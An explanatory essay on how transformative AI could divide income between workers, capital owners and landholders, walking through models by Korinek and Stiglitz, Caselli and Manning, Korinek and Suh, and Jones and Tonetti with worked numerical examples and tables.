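# Who gains from transformative AI: workers, owners of capital, enhanced humans and autonomous machines

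## How income is divided between workers and owners

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did and, at the extreme, do all economically valuable work. Most people live on what they earn by working, so a technology that does their work raises the question of who would receive the income. Economists have studied this question with formal models, scenarios and, more recently, data on wages and jobs. The field has grown quickly. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, presents sixteen papers from a 2025 conference whose contributors had to assume that such a technology exists and work out what follows.

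Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) set much of the agenda with *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They concluded that a technology that partly or fully replaces workers need not lower workers' standard of living. Better technology raises total output, so if redistribution is cheap enough, the winners can compensate the losers and still be better off. But markets do not provide this compensation by themselves, and without it workers might become worse off in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz also sketched two long-run scenarios in which ordinary people could lose, though they admitted these were more speculative. In one, some humans use technology to raise their own abilities far above the normal range. In the other, machines act on their own behalf and compete with people for resources.

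Nine cases bear on whether they were right. Three are theories of full automation: Korinek and Stiglitz's own model of machines that can replace any worker, later models of wages once computers can do all work, and Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's argument about inherited wealth. The other six are studies of AI assistants in today's workplaces, human enhancement, machine autonomy, the scenarios for the United States to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the record of wages and jobs so far, and the proposals for sharing the gains. All nine use the same few ideas about how an economy divides its income.

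### What sets a wage

Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labor and capital. Labor is human work, and capital is everything else, such as a barber's chair and scissors, a factory's equipment, or a data center. An input's marginal product is the extra output that one more unit of it brings.

Suppose a bakery with three bakers makes 240 loaves a day, and with a fourth makes 300. The fourth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. If the bakery paid each baker the value of 50 loaves, a rival could offer 55 and still profit, and the bidding would stop only at 60. The bakers are interchangeable, so all four earn 60. Wages then come to 240 loaves, and (leaving flour aside) the other 60 go to whoever owns the ovens. Now suppose a fifth baker joins the same crowded kitchen and output rises only to 340. The marginal product falls to 40, and so does everyone's wage. Although the owner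 has done nothing, the owner's income rises from 60 loaves to 140.

In a whole economy, too, a wage depends on what one more worker would add, which can be small even when the work as a whole is indispensable. Trammell and Korinek (2020) show in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that if doubling every input doubles output, paying each input its marginal product, the amount one more unit would add, uses up all the output. The part that goes to workers is the labor share, and the rest is the capital share. In the bakery with four bakers, the labor share is 80 percent.

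Measuring the labor share in a real economy takes some guesswork. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* defines it as workers' compensation, including benefits, divided by output. But self-employed people's income mixes pay for their work with a return on their own equipment. To separate the two, the bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. In one analysis the bureau cites, this assumption accounts for about a third of the measured decline in the US labor share.

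### Substitutes and complements

In standard models, more capital raises wages because each worker has more to work with. Acemoglu (2025), in *Capital and Wages*, says this holds only if labor markets are competitive and the growing stock of capital does not change which technologies firms develop and use. AI may well violate the second condition.

Whether more capital also changes the division of income depends on how easily capital can replace labor. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers raise the relative quantity of an input they use when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Inputs are gross substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1. Left and right shoes are the extreme complements, with an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes because they are cheap. Factory-made and handmade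 goods are substitutes. When the Industrial Revolution made factory goods plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* uses water in a desert to show how owners of capital can earn less in total as they accumulate more capital. A few people own all the wells and earn a good living selling water. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until water is plentiful, the price falls proportionally more than the quantity sold rises. The owners' combined income shrinks, and everyone who drinks the water benefits.

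The same can happen to owners of capital. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, and capital per worker doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return on a unit of capital relative to the wage falls to a quarter of its earlier level. Because there is twice as much capital per worker, capital's total earnings halve relative to labor's, and the capital share falls from 40 to 25 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the relative return falls by only about 30 percent, and the capital share rises to just under half.

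Most evidence suggests that capital and labor were complements in past economies. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. They also argue that if capital could have expanded output without more labor, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

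AI could make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. The later, more technical survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023), also titled *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, defines transformative AI as AI that does this. Under almost any standard assumptions, labor's share of income then falls towards zero.

Wages do not necessarily fall when capital can substitute for labor. With two inputs and constant returns to scale, adding capital never lowers the marginal product of labor. Even when capital is a gross substitute for labor, adding more raises the wage a little, unless the substitution is perfect, in which case the wage stays the same. Trammell and Korinek describe one way wages could fall. As robots improve, owners shift capital into them and away from the equipment that people use. In their example, if equipment earns a third of the income in the part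 of the economy that still employs people, wages rise only when the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

### The wage as a slice of output

The link between the labor share and the wage is an identity, true by definition:

wage = labor share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker doubles from 100 to 200 while the labor share falls from 60 to 40 percent. The average wage rises by a third, from 60 to 80, while capital income per worker triples, from 40 to 120. Workers can buy more than before, though they receive a much smaller share of income. With output doubled, the average wage would fall only if the labor share dropped below 30 percent.

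Recent US figures show a mild version of the pattern. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent. The labor share was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Some of such a gap may come from price measures rather than the labor share, because the bureau adjusts output for the prices of what businesses produce and compensation for the prices of what consumers buy. According to the bureau's account of its methods, the difference between those two price measures explains virtually all of the gap between productivity and pay from the early 1970s to about 2000. The identity is exact only when wages are measured in units of output, but workers care about how much their wages buy of things like groceries and rent.

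Automation affects the demand for labor in two opposing ways. It takes tasks away from people (the displacement effect), but it also lowers costs and expands output, which raises the demand for labor in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) presents a model in which the balance between the two depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI capital. Better AI raises wages when this elasticity is below a threshold and lowers them when it is above. Yango places the threshold well above standard estimates of the elasticity. This is reassuring about moderate AI, but less so about AI that can do everything a worker does, because the elasticity would then be very high.

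Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that, for any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labor share, and that the United States and eleven other rich countries all have labor shares above that level. If so, more automation would lower the labor share but raise the average wage. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises wages by about 2.4 percent, and that the falling share contributed around 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

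The identity is safe because it is only arithmetic, but the claim that further automation would raise wages at today's labor shares needs firmer support. Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, and they acknowledge that if the labor share falls because firms have gained market power, wages should fall with it. Their estimate also seems to depend on the units used to measure capital. When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1 (they estimate 0.92 for the United States), their formula for the percentage change in the wage per 1 percent *rise* in the labor share reduces to 1 − λ ln *k*, where λ is the labor share and *k* is capital per hour of work. With a labor share of 0.6 and capital of 200 dollars per hour, the formula gives about −2.2, so a smaller share means higher pay. If the same capital is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, the formula gives about +2.0, so a smaller share means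 lower pay.

### Average and typical

The wage in the identity is an average, so it can rise even when most workers' wages fall. If four workers earn 50 each and a fifth earns 100, their average wage is 60. Suppose AI then makes the fifth worker's skills far more valuable and does part of the others' work, so that the fifth earns 220 and the other four earn 45 each. The average rises by a third to 80, the same proportional increase as in the example above, but the wage of the worker in the middle falls by 10 percent.

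The labor share doesn't show how income is divided among workers, because a chief executive's salary counts as labor income just as a cleaner's does. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models this division with three groups: workers who do what AI can do, workers who help produce AI services, and workers who produce only final goods. As AI improves, total output and the pay of those who help produce AI rise throughout. Pay for the replaceable workers falls during the transition and recovers only later, once it has settled at a constant fraction of a growing economy.

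### Four ways to be worse off

Much of the disagreement about AI and inequality comes from people using "worse off" in different senses. In the narrowest sense, workers are worse off if their real wage falls, meaning an hour of work buys less. Whether it falls depends on what they buy. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that wages might still buy as many manufactured goods while richer bidders drive up the price of land, so that workers end up in cheaper housing farther out, with longer commutes.

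A person can also lose total income, which includes dividends, rent and government transfers as well as pay, and which can move in the opposite direction from the wage. If the five workers owned equal shares of the economy's capital, each one's capital income would rise from 40 to 120, and the four whose pay fell from 50 to 45 would see their total income rise from 90 to 165. In practice, ownership is very uneven. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. For them, a lower wage means a lower income unless the government makes up the difference. The sum need not be large. In this example, restoring the four workers' old pay would take 20 out of a total output of 1,000.

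Some people count workers as losing when their share of total income shrinks. If a worker's income rises from 60 to 80 while output per worker doubles, that worker earns more in absolute terms, but their share of the five-person economy falls from 12 percent to 8. Korinek and Stiglitz leave open how much a falling share should count. They write that if workers care only about absolute income, even a labor share of zero "would not be too bad", provided that wages do not fall.

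The last sense is less power or security, which income figures don't measure. Workers cannot buy insurance against AI lowering their wages, because an affordable policy would have had to be sold before anyone thought seriously about AI. They may also lose political influence. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that industrialists once had reason to support public schooling because they needed educated workers, and that owners of sufficiently capable machines would not. These owners could also use their wealth to resist redistribution. Generous transfers might therefore start and later stop, and people who had come to depend on them would have little bargaining power.

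Autor and Kausik see a parallel in countries that depend on minerals. Workers' share of income there is typically low, wealth is very unequal and the record on democratic freedom is poor. Their counterexample is Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public fund from which most of its citizens plausibly benefit.

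## Machines that can replace any worker: the Korinek and Stiglitz model

Korinek and Stiglitz began with the extreme case, in which a machine can do anything a worker can. Their model has one product, which firms make with capital and labor, and the labor can come from people or machines:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital, H is human labor, M is machine labor, and F is the rule that turns inputs into output. Because the formula adds H and M, the two are perfect substitutes. An employer cares only about their total and will replace a person with a machine worker as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper. K covers the buildings and equipment that both kinds of worker need, so a robot bricklayer counts as M and its scaffolding as K.

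The model also assumes that doubling every input doubles output and that markets are competitive, so each input earns its marginal product. People and machine workers therefore earn the same wage, although a machine's wage goes to its owner. In the bakery described earlier, a robot baker would have had the same effect as the fifth baker, lowering every baker's pay and raising the oven owner's income.

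### One more machine worker

The proof starts from Euler's theorem, the formal version of the point that paying every input its marginal product uses up all the output. Write L for total labor, H + M. Write F_L for the marginal product of labor, which is the wage, and F_K for the marginal product of capital, which is the return on a unit of capital. Then:

L × F_L + K × F_K = F

Now add one small unit of machine labor and leave capital as it is. Output, on the right, rises by F_L. On the left, there is one more worker to pay (F_L), the pay of all the existing workers changes (L × F_LL), and so do the earnings of all the existing capital (K × F_KL). Here F_LL is the change in the wage when labor grows by one unit, and F_KL is the change in the return on capital. So:

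F_L + L × F_LL + K × F_KL = F_L

Subtracting F_L from both sides leaves:

L × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0

The first term is negative because the wage falls when more workers share the same capital. The second term must therefore be positive and equally large. The new machine earns what it adds to output, and its arrival also transfers money from those who supply labor to those who own capital. This transfer is zero-sum, and the owners of capital have done nothing to earn it, which is why proposals for sharing the gains include taxing the windfall.

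Suppose output is Y = K^0.4 × (H + M)^0.6, with 100 units of capital (K), 100 people (H) and, at first, no machine workers (M). Output is then 100, the wage is 0.60 and each unit of capital earns 0.40. The first machine worker adds about 0.60 to output and earns about that much. It also lowers the wage by about 0.0024, so the 100 people lose about 0.24 in total and the owners of capital gain the same amount.

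With 100 machine workers the effect is large:

| | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | People earn | Machine workers earn | Capital earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 100 units of capital | 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 machine workers added | 152 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 45 | 45 | 61 |
| Capital then doubles | 200 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

The wage falls by about a quarter. In the second row, capital gains more than people lose because later machine workers also push down the pay of earlier ones.

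The proof does not require K to be capital. K could stand for any input that machines cannot replace, such as land or workers whose skills machines cannot copy. The suppliers of that input gain at the expense of the workers machines can replace.

### When capital catches up

Once each unit of capital earns 0.61 instead of 0.40, investors have a reason to build more of it. If the capital stock doubles to 200, there is again one unit per worker, and the wage returns to 0.60. People earn 60, as they did at the start, but output has doubled, so their share of income has fallen from 60 percent to 30 percent. If investors keep adding machine workers and capital at the same rate, the human share falls towards zero while the wage stays where it is. Korinek and Stiglitz note that such an economy could grow indefinitely by accumulating machines and capital, without further invention.

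The recovery could take a long time. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research in which the capital stock takes decades to adjust after a major labor-saving technology, and the scenarios for the United States to 2030 give figures for slow adjustment. But if investors expect machine workers and build the factories and offices in advance, wages may rise for a while before they fall. This assumes that capital built for people is just as useful to machines.

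Caselli and Manning (2019) proved a much more general result in *Robot Arithmetic*. Their economy can have any number of goods and kinds of worker, and the new technology can take any form, as long as it lets firms produce more from the same inputs. They assume competition, constant returns to scale and a constant interest rate, and they compare the economy's long-run state with and without the technology. Under these assumptions, at least one kind of worker must earn a higher real wage with the technology. The average wage must also rise if investment goods, such as machinery, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In most data they have become cheaper.

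When the interest rate is constant, the supply of capital is perfectly elastic, meaning that savers will provide any amount at that rate. An employer can then always keep producing in the old way and paying the old wage, so a new technique has to offer workers at least as much. Suppose a unit of output takes one worker, paid 0.60, and one unit of capital, which costs 0.40. A new technique takes half a worker and 1.5 units of capital. At the old prices it costs 0.90 instead of 1.00, so firms adopt it and bid for workers until the extra profit is gone. If capital still costs 0.40, the wage rises by a third, to 0.80, even though each unit of output takes half as much labor.

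Workers as a group receive the whole gain. Caselli and Manning show that, with one good, total pay is output minus the cost of capital. New capital adds just enough output to cover its own cost and old capital earns what it did before, so the rest goes to labor. In *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, Manning explains that this happens because labor is the only input whose supply is fixed, and gains go to the fixed factor.

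The result can fail in the same example, because the new technique needs three times as much capital per worker. If this demand pushes the return on capital from 0.40 to 0.48, the capital in each unit of output costs 0.72, which leaves 0.28 for half a worker, or a wage of 0.56. According to the Digitopoly blog post *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), the economist Herbert Simon published the core of this argument in 1965 and concluded that better technology could lower real wages only through a shortage of capital.

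Most workers can fall behind even when the average wage rises. Caselli and Manning allow for the wages of some kinds of worker to fall to zero. They also construct a case, which they do not present as realistic, in which even the average wage falls. In that case, the technology makes capital much more productive in consumer industries but does not make capital goods cheaper to produce, so the gain goes to the owners of existing capital.

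If people could move freely between occupations, wages in all of them would rise together. Manning offers some evidence that they can, given time. Between 1980 and 2012, employment in individual US occupations changed greatly while relative wages changed only modestly. But three decades is most of a working life, and much of the adjustment may have come from young people choosing different careers. The adjustment also depended on employers still needing people in some occupations.

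### Will capital stay cheap?

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, dispute the assumption that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same return. In their model families sometimes lose their fortunes, for instance when a spendthrift heir takes over. The economy can hold a larger stock of capital only if the remaining owners accumulate faster, and for that they need a permanently higher return. In the simplest version:

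return on wealth − discount rate = p × σ × capital share

The discount rate measures households' impatience, and p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune. σ measures how much households dislike uneven spending over time, and the capital share is net of wear and tear. If p is 4 percent and σ is 2, a rise in the capital share from 20 to 30 percent permanently raises the return by 0.8 percentage points. Part of the gain from automation now goes to owners of wealth, and wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run.

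Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on US investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though the interest rate on safe assets has fallen. When they simulate the automation of routine jobs over that period, real wages fall at the bottom and middle of the income distribution. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because they set the amount of automation to explain the whole decline in the labor share, which may also have had other causes.

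Manning accepts that wages could fall in this way but argues that workers would be suffering from too little investment rather than too much. One remedy would be a financial system that channels more savings into productive capital.

Machines that can replace any worker could raise the return on capital more simply, by competing with buildings and equipment for the same savings. In the running example, capital earns 40 percent. A machine worker that costs 1.5 units of output to build and earns a wage of 0.60 also returns 40 percent, leaving aside wear and running costs. Replacing people starts to be profitable at that building cost.

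If the price halves to 0.75, a machine worker returns 80 percent at first, so investors build machine workers instead of equipment until the two returns are equal. This happens at half a unit of equipment per worker, where the wage is 0.45 and the return is 61 percent, as in the second row of the table. As the economy grows, investors keep building both in the same proportion, so this time the wage stays at 0.45 instead of recovering.

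So the benign outcome, an unchanged wage, depends on machine workers still costing about as much as they did when they first became worth building. If they keep getting cheaper, the wage keeps falling. This fits the bleaker version of the argument that Korinek and Stiglitz presented a few months later in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2018). In that version, the cost of owning and using an AI machine determines the wage, which could fall below what a person needs to live on.

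The theorem in *Robot Arithmetic* does not rule this out, because it assumes that the return on capital stays the same. Caselli and Manning treat robots that are identical to people as a special case. Labor would then no longer be a fixed factor, and their method, which compares economies only after they have settled, would give a wage of zero and a price of zero for every good. They call this total abundance and say that describing how an economy could get there would require a model of the transition.

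### Land and other fixed factors

So far every input except human labor has been expandable. Suppose instead that production also needs land, and that nobody can make more of it:

Y = K^0.3 × land^0.1 × (H + M)^0.6

With 100 of each input and no machines, output is again 100 and the wage is 0.60. Capital earns 30 and land earns 10. If 100 machine workers are added and the capital stock then doubles, as before, output rises to about 187 instead of 200, because the amount of land stays the same. The wage recovers only to 0.56, about 7 percent below where it started, while the total rent on land rises from 10 to about 19.

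Even this is slightly too optimistic, because at that point a unit of capital earns 0.28, less than the original 0.30. If investors require 0.30, they stop building when the capital stock reaches about 181, and the wage ends up 9 percent lower.

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that when a necessary input, such as land, cannot be reproduced, human wages eventually fall and the owners of that input receive the gains. Competition drives the earnings of machines and capital down to what they cost to build and use, but no competitor can produce more land, so its rent rises. Returning to the old way of working would not restore the old wage, because employers would still have to pay the higher rent.

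The same principle makes workers the winners in *Robot Arithmetic*. Caselli and Manning agree that a different fixed factor could take labor's place, such as a rare earth needed to build robots. They differ from Korinek and Stiglitz on whether such a factor exists and how tight a constraint it would be. Manning asks what it would be, while Korinek and Stiglitz point to land and energy. People also need land to live on, and machines that compete with them for resources would make that need harder to meet.

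How much wages fall depends heavily on how important land is in production. With the exponent of 0.1, each doubling of total labor and capital lowers the wage by about 7 percent, so halving the wage takes roughly a thousandfold expansion. With an exponent of 0.2 for both land and capital, a 32-fold expansion halves it. The example also leaves out all other technical progress. If general productivity rose by a little over 7 percent per doubling, the wage would stay constant when the exponent is 0.1.

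Such improvements might come when they are needed. Korinek and Stiglitz draw on a theory from the 1960s in which inventors concentrate on whichever input takes the largest share of costs. If land is hard to replace (an elasticity of substitution below 1), its share of income grows as it becomes scarcer, and inventors shift towards finding ways to use it more efficiently. The pace of that research determines the long-run rate of growth.

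### Are machines ever perfect substitutes?

The same theory suggests that automation should slow as labor's share of income shrinks, because there is less to gain from replacing workers and inventors should turn to making capital more productive. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this would keep machines from replacing workers completely, because shortly before full replacement the wages still to be saved might be large enough to make the last step worthwhile.

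Firms might also keep people on after machines become cheaper. Fornino and Manera (2020) study machines and workers that are perfect substitutes in production but differ in how quickly a firm can adjust their numbers. If demand is unpredictable, and machines are costly to install and remove while workers can be hired and fired quickly, the firm uses machines for its steady business and people for the peaks. People still have work, but as a series of short jobs. In their simulation of US manufacturing, cheaper robots cause relatively few job losses. The argument applies better to factory robots than to software, because a firm can rent computing capacity by the hour, faster than it can hire anyone.

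Wages also depend on competition. A company that alone controls a new technique can keep the gain by charging more for it, but this would not lower wages below their old level as long as rivals could still use the old technique with capital at the old price. Caselli and Manning find that their main result holds if mark-ups (the margin of price over cost) are constant, but that wages could fall if the technology raised mark-ups.

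### When people build the AI

The Korinek and Stiglitz model takes the cost of machine workers as given and includes no workers who build them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* instead treats AI as a product of labor. Its model has three groups of workers: substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders; complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, who build AI but are also useful elsewhere; and final-goods workers, such as nurses.

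Each group's pay depends on its relation to AI. As long as firms use both AI and substitutable workers for the same tasks, those workers' wage must equal the price of AI, which falls as AI improves. AI companies and other firms compete for the complementary workers, so their pay grows faster than output. The final-goods workers earn a constant share of output, so their pay grows at the same rate as the economy. The rates match because the model uses a convenient production function, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the main inputs.

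One of the paper's own examples has three groups of equal size, which matter equally in making final goods, and AI built half by substitutable and half by complementary workers. Setting every starting value to 100, its formulas give:

| AI productivity | Output | Substitutable workers' wage | Final-goods workers' wage | Complementary workers' wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (firms begin to use AI) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
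| 173 (AI has replaced all substitutable workers in final goods) | 110 | 55 | 110 | 165 |
| 1,039 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Substitutable workers lose almost half their pay during a transition that raises output by only a tenth. AI must then improve a further sixfold before their pay returns to its original level, and by that time everyone else's pay has at least doubled. Their pay recovers only because they can find work building AI. If they cannot, it keeps falling. If AI can also replace them in building AI, the gap between their pay and that of complementary workers never stops widening.

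The model has no owners of capital, and under competition all income is wages. The paper points out that suppliers of other scarce inputs to AI, such as chips, energy or data, would gain in the same way as the engineers. If AI needs few engineers but a lot of computing hardware and electricity, much of the gain shown in the table for complementary workers could go to the owners of those inputs instead.

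During the transition, workers who retrain earn more, but retraining doesn't change the ratio between the wages of workers who complement AI and those of workers it can replace. That ratio depends on how productive AI is and how firms make it, not on how many workers there are of each kind. If many translators become engineers, engineers' wages fall, AI becomes cheaper, and the remaining translators' wages fall in the same proportion.

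The tax needed to compensate the losers depends on how much they are meant to receive. One version of the model has only substitutable and complementary workers, equal in number and in importance for final goods, and only complementary workers build the AI. To keep substitutable workers at their original pay, the government has to tax complementary workers at a rate that peaks at 25 percent, when AI is four times as productive as at the start. The rate falls to 19 percent by the time AI is 16 times as productive, because complementary workers' pay has grown so much. If both groups are to gain equally, the rate keeps rising, from 37.5 percent to 47 percent between the same two points. These taxes do not reduce output because the model assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax rate.

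A monopoly seller of AI would restrict supply to keep the price up, which would slow the fall in substitutable workers' wages but also reduce total output. Taxing the monopoly's profits would not raise enough to compensate those workers at first, because the profits start out smaller than the workers' losses. In the paper's simulation, the profits cover the losses only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms began to use it.

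## Wages when computers can do all work: Korinek and Suh, and Restrepo

Korinek and Stiglitz consider a machine that replaces a whole worker at once. Machines have more often taken over jobs one task at a time, and workers have moved to the tasks that remained. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out what happens to wages as those remaining tasks run out. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can.

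### Tasks in order of complexity

Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks far smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and grading problem sets. They assume that the list of tasks never changes and that new jobs only combine old tasks in new ways. For example, someone who writes prompts for an AI system decides what they want, types a request and checks the answer, all of which people did before AI.

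The tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh suggest measuring by the compute (computing capacity) a machine needs to perform them. This measure often differs from how hard a task feels to a person. Multiplying large numbers takes almost no compute, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a great deal.

At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. Below it, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labor. Above it, only people can do the work. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of one kind holds back output as a whole. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks and A the general level of productivity, output is:

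Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula holds as long as labor is scarce enough for all of it to go to tasks that machines cannot do. One of the paper's examples has ten units of capital for each unit of labor, and tasks that replace one another very poorly (σ = 0.2). With A set to 1, the formula gives:

| Tasks machines can do | Capital per automated task | Labor per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labor share |
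|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 11.5 | 7.7 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation helps workers at first. They can concentrate on fewer tasks, and because those tasks are the scarce ones, nearly all the extra income goes to labor. The wage peaks when machines can do about 82 percent of the tasks. By the time machines can do 91 percent, the wage has fallen by 85 percent, while output has risen by a third.

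This collapse comes well before full automation, when only people can still do the remaining 9 percent of tasks. It happens because so many workers have crowded into those tasks that one more worker adds no more than one more machine does elsewhere. Beyond that point, some people do work that machines could do, and a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital.

Labor loses its scarcity when the share of tasks machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. The elasticity of substitution doesn't affect this threshold, but more capital raises it. The threshold is 91 percent with 10 units of capital per unit of labor and 99 percent with 100.

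### The race between automation and capital

Wages therefore depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep labor scarce. Suppose that there is no limit to how complex human work can be, so that some tasks always remain, and that the share left to people shrinks at a constant rate. With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, long-run wage growth is as follows:

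| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| Above 18% | None, after the wage has fallen to the return on capital |

Faster automation makes wages grow faster as long as the rate of automation is no more than 9 percent a year, because it puts plentiful capital to use on more tasks. Above 9 percent, capital becomes the constraint. The capital stock can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run, and if automation is faster than that, labor eventually stops being scarce.

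These thresholds are well above 1 percent a year, which is roughly the pace that matches past growth. But they depend on the generous assumption that each unit of capital in a fully automated economy would produce half its own value in output every year. If it produced 30 percent, the two thresholds would be 4 and 8 percent.

Human abilities may also have a ceiling, because the brain's capacity to compute is finite. Machines would then become able to do the last human task on a definite date. Korinek and Suh prove that the wage would collapse by that date no matter how much people saved, because more capital raises the wage only while some task still needs a person.

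They simulate four scenarios, all of which start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and labor earning 66 percent of income:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise forever, roughly in line with output growth of 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
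| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years are the two ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in May 2023. In both AGI scenarios, output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. In the last scenario, wages recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

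Korinek and Suh's starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.40 units of output. After the collapse, the wage is 0.50, about 64 percent lower. Machines do 61 percent of tasks at the start. If the capital stock never grew, the wage would be highest with machines doing 58 percent of tasks, so any wage increase from the starting point has to come from new capital.

Korinek and Suh picked a conventional elasticity of 0.5 for illustration, so this does not refute Autor and Kausik, who put the United States on the other side of the peak.

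### Ways out of the collapse

In these simulations general productivity, A, never improves. After the collapse the wage equals A, so it would rise again if technology improved. Korinek and Suh show that if machines also do enough of the research, technology improves ever faster and wages grow without limit, even as labor's share of output declines. They expect fixed factors, such as minerals, to stop this growth eventually.

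Society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic" if people keep doing them after machines can do them just as well. With enough such jobs, labor stays scarce. But they doubt that all nostalgic jobs would last. For example, leaving verdicts to people might become hard to defend if AI judges proved much less biased than human ones.

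A government that cared only about wages would go further and ration automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would change nothing for 14 years and then slow automation to the pace at which wages grow fastest. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost 100 percent of what it could have produced. Even a small part of that lost output could pay workers more than the policy does.

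This assumes that workers are alike. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can perform. In that case, wages fall to the return on capital for workers whose skills machines have overtaken and keep rising for the others. If there is no limit to human skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more, while the share of workers earning the lower wage approaches 100 percent.

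A shortage of chips could limit the fall in wages for a while. When machines suddenly become able to do many new tasks, the compute needed for them doesn't exist yet, so people keep doing the work. As firms install more compute, it earns very high returns and wages fall. Once people have all left those tasks, further investment raises wages again. Compute ends up earning the same return as any other capital because, unlike land, it can be produced in greater quantities.

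### Weak links

The last, hardest tasks to automate affect output as well as wages. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links and argue that they will slow the whole process. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

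Suppose AI became infinitely productive at a set of tasks that accounts for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Cognitive work might account for a third of output, and modest differences in the elasticity greatly change the gain from making it infinitely productive. Output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, rise by half with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75.

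Their evidence for weak links comes from history. They estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they perform at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from automating more tasks. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth since then.

To measure how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate when each was automated. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

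They then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

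These figures are from March 2026. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) discusses a version in which the fastest case reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

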